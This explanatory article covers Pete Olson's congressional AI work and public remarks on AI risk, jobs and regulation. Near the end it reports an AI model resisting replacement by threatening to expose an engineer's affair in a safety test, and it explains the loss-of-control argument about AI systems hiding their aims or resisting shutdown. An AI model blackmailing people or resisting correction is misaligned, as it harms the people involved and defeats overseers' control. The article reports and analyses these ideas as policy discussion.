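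This bill focused on research. It would set up a committee of federal agencies, supported by a permanent White House office, to plan and coordinate their work on AI research, standards and education. An advisory committee would help with the plan, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. The bill therefore included the coordination Olson had called for in December and a version of the advisory committee he and Delaney had proposed in 2017. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020* puts the funding at nearly $6.5 billion over five years and calls the bill Congress's most ambitious attempt so far to advance AI.

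H.R. 6216 eventually had 17 sponsors, 11 of them Democrats, but it died in committee, as LegiScan's *US HB6216* shows. By then, Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, had offered an amendment based on it during the House Armed Services Committee's work on the annual defense bill, and the amendment stayed in the final version, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative* (2020).

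President Trump vetoed the defense bill, but the House voted 322 to 87 to override him on December 28, 2020, and the Senate did the same by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) called its AI provisions the most substantial federal legislation on AI up to then. An article from the think tank CNAS (2020) described the initiative as the closest thing to a national AI strategy that Congress had formally endorsed.

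It became law two days before Olson's last term ended. He was one of six original sponsors, whereas his earlier measure on emergency power orders, which also passed inside a larger law, was his own. Johnson and Lucas developed the initiative, and Horn got it into the defense bill. The Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* also lists the initiative among that caucus' accomplishments.

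### The letter to the White House

The AI effort Olson most clearly led in 2020 was a letter asking the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to finish its guidance to agencies on regulating AI by the end of the year. Trump had called for the guidance in a February 2019 executive order, but by August 2020 OMB had produced only a draft. Olson and Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, on August 20. Fourteen other members signed U.S. Congress' *Letter to OMB Director on AI Guidance* (2020), bringing the total to eight Republicans and eight Democrats. They warned that China was developing its own standards and that the European Commission expected to propose AI legislation in early 2021.

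Vought issued the guidance on November 17, about six weeks before their deadline. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) gave agencies ten principles to consider, including public participation, fairness, and safety and security. Agencies had to weigh how a new rule would affect innovation, and they could choose pilot programs or voluntary frameworks instead of regulating.

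Olson and DelBene welcomed the guidance in a press release that wrongly described it as a government-wide approach to "how federal agencies can implement AI systems". Vought's memo covers AI that people develop and use outside the federal government, and it explicitly excludes the government's own use. The release's description is closer to the guidance that the AI in Government Act would require a month later. The August letter had more accurately called the guidance a benchmark for future regulation.

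In the release, which appears in The Katy News' *Trump Administration Issues Artificial Intelligence Guidance Following Olson, DelBene Urging* (2020), DelBene said that the administration had acted "at our urging". The letter may have brought the date forward, but it probably did no more than that, because the executive order already required the guidance and a draft already existed.

### The caucus since 2021

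Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican who had signed the letter, replaced Olson as McNerney's co-chair. Eshoo, one of the original seven members, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, became vice chairs. The new leaders started AI Across America, a series of forums with the nonprofit SeedAI on bringing AI education, training and research to more parts of the country, according to Vote Smart's *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*.

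Eshoo later became the Democratic chair. She told the Associated Press that the caucus was a "safe place" for lawmakers to ask questions and that "there isn't a bad or silly question," a description that could also have applied under Delaney and Olson in 2017.

In July 2026 the Congressional AI Caucus had two Republican chairs, McCaul and Jay Obernolte of California, and two Democratic chairs, Don Beyer of Virginia and Doris Matsui of California. Its mission statement still used the wording of the 2017 launch. Outsiders can't easily tell how active the caucus was in 2025 and 2026, because informal briefings leave few public records.

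The House has since formed other AI groups. While he was the caucus's vice chair, Obernolte led a separate House task force on AI's benefits and risks and on whether the technology needed guardrails, as the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes. In December 2025 House Democrats created their own commission on AI. Its briefings with companies, academics and civil society groups resemble what Delaney and Olson set up, but the commission serves one party and also helps write that party's AI agenda, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

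Some of the caucus's leaders have moved on to legislation. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for a national law on AI in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, though they were not writing on behalf of the caucus.

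## What did he say about the risks and regulation of AI?

Olson made public remarks on AI from the launch of the AI Caucus in 2017 until his last months in office. Most are a sentence or two from an interview or a conference panel, and he doesn't appear to have ever set out his views at length. As a result, when his remarks seem to contradict each other, it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind.

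Olson was optimistic about AI at first. In the caucus's launch statement, which Vote Smart reprints, he said AI was "no longer science fiction" and agreed with Delaney that it would be "a positive transformational force".

### From "won't happen" to "something to be scared of"

In July 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". NPR asked Olson about Musk's warnings that October, in the interview that GBH (2017) excerpts. Olson said Musk was playing to people's fear of change and was afraid of it himself. He said of the idea that AI could take over the world, "That won't happen." He described AI as machines that learn from what they have done and become "sort of intelligent" in the process, and he thought this would be a tremendous benefit to the country.

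A month later, he sounded less sure after attending a congressional briefing titled "Machines that Learn: Can They Also Be Taught Human Values?" PJ Media's *Congressman* reports that he said the machines had access to all sorts of information and did "things we can't imagine". He said they could learn as people do and apply a kind of reasoning. It was all a program, he added, but "we've got to get control of it because it's pretty scary".

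By December 2018 he was optimistic again. He told an audience in Washington that America should embrace AI, and suggested it could help with cancer, cyberattacks and drunk driving, according to Axios' *The Reality of the Artificial* (2018). At the December 2019 conference on AI in government, he complained that smart people "bring up AI and they say Armageddon". GovCIO Media & Research quotes his answer: "These machines will never become humans…we control what they'll do."

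On October 23, 2020, Olson and McNerney spoke at an online event about the AI in Government Act. Smith quotes Olson as saying of AI, "It's something to be scared of, there are biases and ethical issues." Olson added that without quick federal action, the country would be "overtaken by China and other nations".

He may have said "nothing to be scared of". That would fit everything else he said after 2017, and "nothing" is easy to mishear on a video call. But the printed version makes sense too, because he went straight on to discuss bias and ethics. The panel also included Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who specializes in algorithmic discrimination, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Governing AI Effectively* (2020), so bias was an obvious topic. No recording or transcript of the event appears to be public, so the quotation is poor evidence that Olson had come to share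 Musk's view.

### What he worried about

Most of these statements are consistent with each other if Olson distinguished between what people might do with AI and what AI might do by itself. He never made that distinction explicitly, but nearly every danger he described in any detail came from how people might use AI.

Olson was bothered that his pickup truck told the dealership when a tire was low or the oil needed changing, and he joked to PJ Media that it was "narcing on me". He reasoned that if a car can send information out, someone can also get in, and might take over the steering of a self-driving car. He wanted continual testing to find the weak points before "the bad guys" did. He also thought personal data needed protection, but he didn't say what law should provide it.

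Olson also worried about bias, and in April 2018 he and Delaney asked Facebook what it was doing about it. In December 2019 he said that people have natural biases and have to "keep those out of the programs". That account was a bit off, because a system that learns from examples can pick up bias from them even if its programmers have none. Megan Smith, a former federal chief technology officer, made roughly this point at a Washington Post Live event where Olson also spoke. MeriTalk reported her saying that an AI could look at all the media we have and "make the same world".

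Olson worried about rival countries such as China, rather than machines, taking over. He told the December 2019 conference that the US was competing with countries that "want to take the world over", Federal Times reported.

The "pretty scary" remark from 2017 is harder to fit in. Olson was talking about machines that learn and reason, as well as the information they could reach. If people still had to get control of AI in 2017, it's unclear why he could say in 2019 that they had it. The briefing may have changed his mind for a while. But in the same interview he used "scary" for criminals who "grab data", so he may have been using the word loosely. On balance, his statements about misuse are consistent, but he was rather careless when he talked about control.

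### Jobs

Olson was consistently relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. At the Washington Post event he predicted that AI would bring different but better-paid work, and gave IBM and Amazon as examples of companies retraining their staff. He said AI made a worker "better, more viable, more efficient", and he praised community colleges for preparing people. He accepted that some workers would have to change jobs. In December 2019 he cited computer hardware companies that had moved into software and services as a historical comparison.

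His fellow co-chairs shared much of this optimism but were more specific about who might lose. Delaney told NPR that innovation had always created more jobs than it destroyed, but he said at the Axios event that change divides an unprepared country into winners and "people who get left behind". McNerney said AI would take over some parts of a job, and workers could build new opportunities from the parts it couldn't do.

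Steve LeVine, who edited Axios's coverage of the future, was blunter at the same event. He said it was "not true" that everyone would end up with a better job, and he expected "a tornado" to hit the workplace within a decade.

The historical argument is still popular. Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow* reports that in 2026 Jay Obernolte, one of the AI Caucus's current Republican chairs, cited the printing press and the internet when he rejected the idea that AI would leave people with fewer jobs. Other members are much more worried. Dave Min, a California Democrat, said at a House roundtable on AI that without serious preparation he feared "a revolution on our hands", according to an article his office republished.

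Olson's comparison has two weaknesses. A company that switches from hardware to software may survive without keeping the same workers. And past technologies left people plenty of tasks that machines couldn't do, but a sufficiently general AI might not. Neither point shows that mass unemployment is coming, but the historical record alone isn't enough to rule it out.

### A "soft, soft touch"

His view of regulation changed little. In November 2017 he said the market "will do what the market will do", and that Congress should make sure companies developed AI safely and respected privacy and individual rights. Otherwise, he said, Congress's job was "don't get in the way". MeriTalk reported that in September 2019 he called for a "soft, soft touch with regulation" and said the government should "trust the private sector".

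McNerney was on the same stage and disagreed, at least in tone. Both men thought data security and bias were important, but McNerney said "we need to put standards out there". In June 2020 he said on a podcast from INFORMS (2020), a professional society for analytics, that the country should put guardrails in place against job displacement and bias.

Olson and McNerney differed less in practice than this suggests. Olson backed McNerney's bill on the government's own use of AI, and in 2020 he pressed the White House to finish its guidance on regulating AI outside government. When the guidance came out, he praised Trump for addressing "the current uncertainty that surrounds AI governance", in a press release that The Katy News carried. Olson's idea of a light touch could include written principles, especially if they helped companies know what to expect. But the principles in the guidance left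 agencies free to choose voluntary frameworks, and McNerney wanted something firmer.

Delaney gave rules a bigger role in preventing disaster. When NPR raised Musk's warnings, he imagined AI-equipped drones killing 10,000 people in 30 seconds, but said there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before anything like that happened. Some would come in the programming, and some in transparency and in rules that government and business wrote together. He argued in 2018 that the country could have both "extraordinary innovation" and consumer safeguards, starting with giving people some control over their data.

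Delaney's answer is better than Olson's because it treats safety as something people have to work for. It also depends on people using those opportunities. David Danks, a Carnegie Mellon University philosopher who spoke at the 2017 briefing on human values, thought the US was already missing some. He told PJ Media that the European Union had taken a hard line on personal data, while the US had "sort of abdicated". Technology companies were making the decisions, and judges and regulators were going along with whatever seemed right to them. Danks wanted regulators who understood the technology, which fits the caucus's motto. But his complaint is a problem for a soft touch, since companies keep making decisions while Congress learns.

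Olson was less hesitant about spending. "Our job right now is to get more money," he said in September 2019, and he thought China could be outspending the US government on AI by four to one. He declined to endorse any spending bill that day, but six months later he was an original sponsor of the National AI Initiative Act, which included billions of dollars for research. McNerney agreed that the government was spending too little.

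This urgency is hard to reconcile with his 2017 comment about driverless cars that "we have to just not rush it and take our time". He had also said that AI was coming quickly but "the speed is up to us". By 2020 he mainly feared that the US would be too slow, and he never appears to have explained how a country could race China and also take its time.

### Could AI take over without becoming human?

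Olson had good reason to be skeptical in 2017, because AI products such as Siri were too limited for anyone to lose control of the world to them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player that May, but it could not do anything else. Even two years later, Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, told a House hearing about the field's progress in terms of "narrow AI", systems that do a single task such as giving directions or a weather forecast. According to a policy paper from around 2018 in the National Security Archive, the AI products of the day were "largely limited to solving specific discrete tasks".

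But Musk was warning about what AI might become, so neither the limits of the systems in use that year nor Olson's other replies show that he was wrong. Even if Musk was afraid of change, he could still have been right. Machines probably "will never become humans", but the worry researchers usually describe doesn't depend on machines becoming human.

The argument is roughly that a modern AI system may learn a goal slightly different from the one its developers had in mind, because they train it, adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. If the system is also good at planning, it may work out that it can't reach its goal once people correct it or switch it off. It then has a reason to hide what it is doing or to resist, whatever the goal is, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't hate people or want to be human. With enough ability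 and access to computers, money or weapons, such a system could become very hard to stop.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no easy way for people to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. A skeptic can doubt any of the several steps in the argument, for example by expecting developers to catch bad goals in testing. Olson didn't challenge any of the steps. He came closest to the argument when he told NPR that the machines learn from experience, and told PJ Media that they do things "we can't imagine". Both points make it harder to be sure that "we control what they'll do".

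*2001*, the film Olson blamed for misleading his generation, is closer to this worry than his own version of it. The film's computer, which never tries to become human, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, because it thinks they will endanger the mission.

In 2017, Olson and Delaney brought up films mainly to calm people down about AI. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, instead played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn that the risks grow as AI gets more powerful. He described the film's villains as "a rogue AI army" that had "broken loose from human control" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

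### How his claims have held up

Olson's best prediction, which he made to NPR in 2017, was that driverless cars would greatly reduce fatal accidents and let elderly, wounded and disabled people get around again. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by the robotaxi company Waymo's own researchers, found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had. Olson was talking about deaths, which are too rare to measure well over 56.7 million miles, but the drop in serious crashes is very large.

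Olson was right that driverless cars would be safer, but partly for the wrong reason. He thought they would be safer "because they will all be talking to each other", whereas Waymo's cars rely mainly on their own sensors and software. He also expected people to find it hard to trust a car without a driver. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, said in April 2025 that Waymo's cars were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

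Driverless cars have also hurt people. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. About three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company paused its driverless cars nationwide. Olson had expected mistakes, said "we'll learn from those mistakes", and thought that lawsuits would settle who was liable. But a lawsuit over one crash would not have taken the other cars off the road within weeks, as the regulator did.

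His claim about control has held up less well. In *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, the AI company Anthropic (2025) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails indicating that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan, though Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it few other options.

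People were in control in one sense, since this was a test and the engineer did not exist. Such testing is one of Delaney's opportunities for human intervention. But Olson had said that people control what the machines do, and Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, had built a model that behaved in ways the company didn't want. Anthropic judged such extreme behavior to be rare and hard to bring about, and released the model. Such a judgment protects people only if the tests catch the problems that matter.

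In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that would require companies to get a license from an independent oversight body to develop the most advanced models. It would also let people sue AI companies over harm. The lawsuit provision resembles what Olson said about car accidents and lawsuits, but licensing goes far beyond anything he proposed.

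Hawley and Blumenthal followed it with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Their bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they take part. That approach places little trust in the private sector, and Hawley, like Olson, is a Republican.

Olson doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about AI since he left Congress, though his biography at the Lone Star Flight Museum lists the AI Caucus among the groups he formed.
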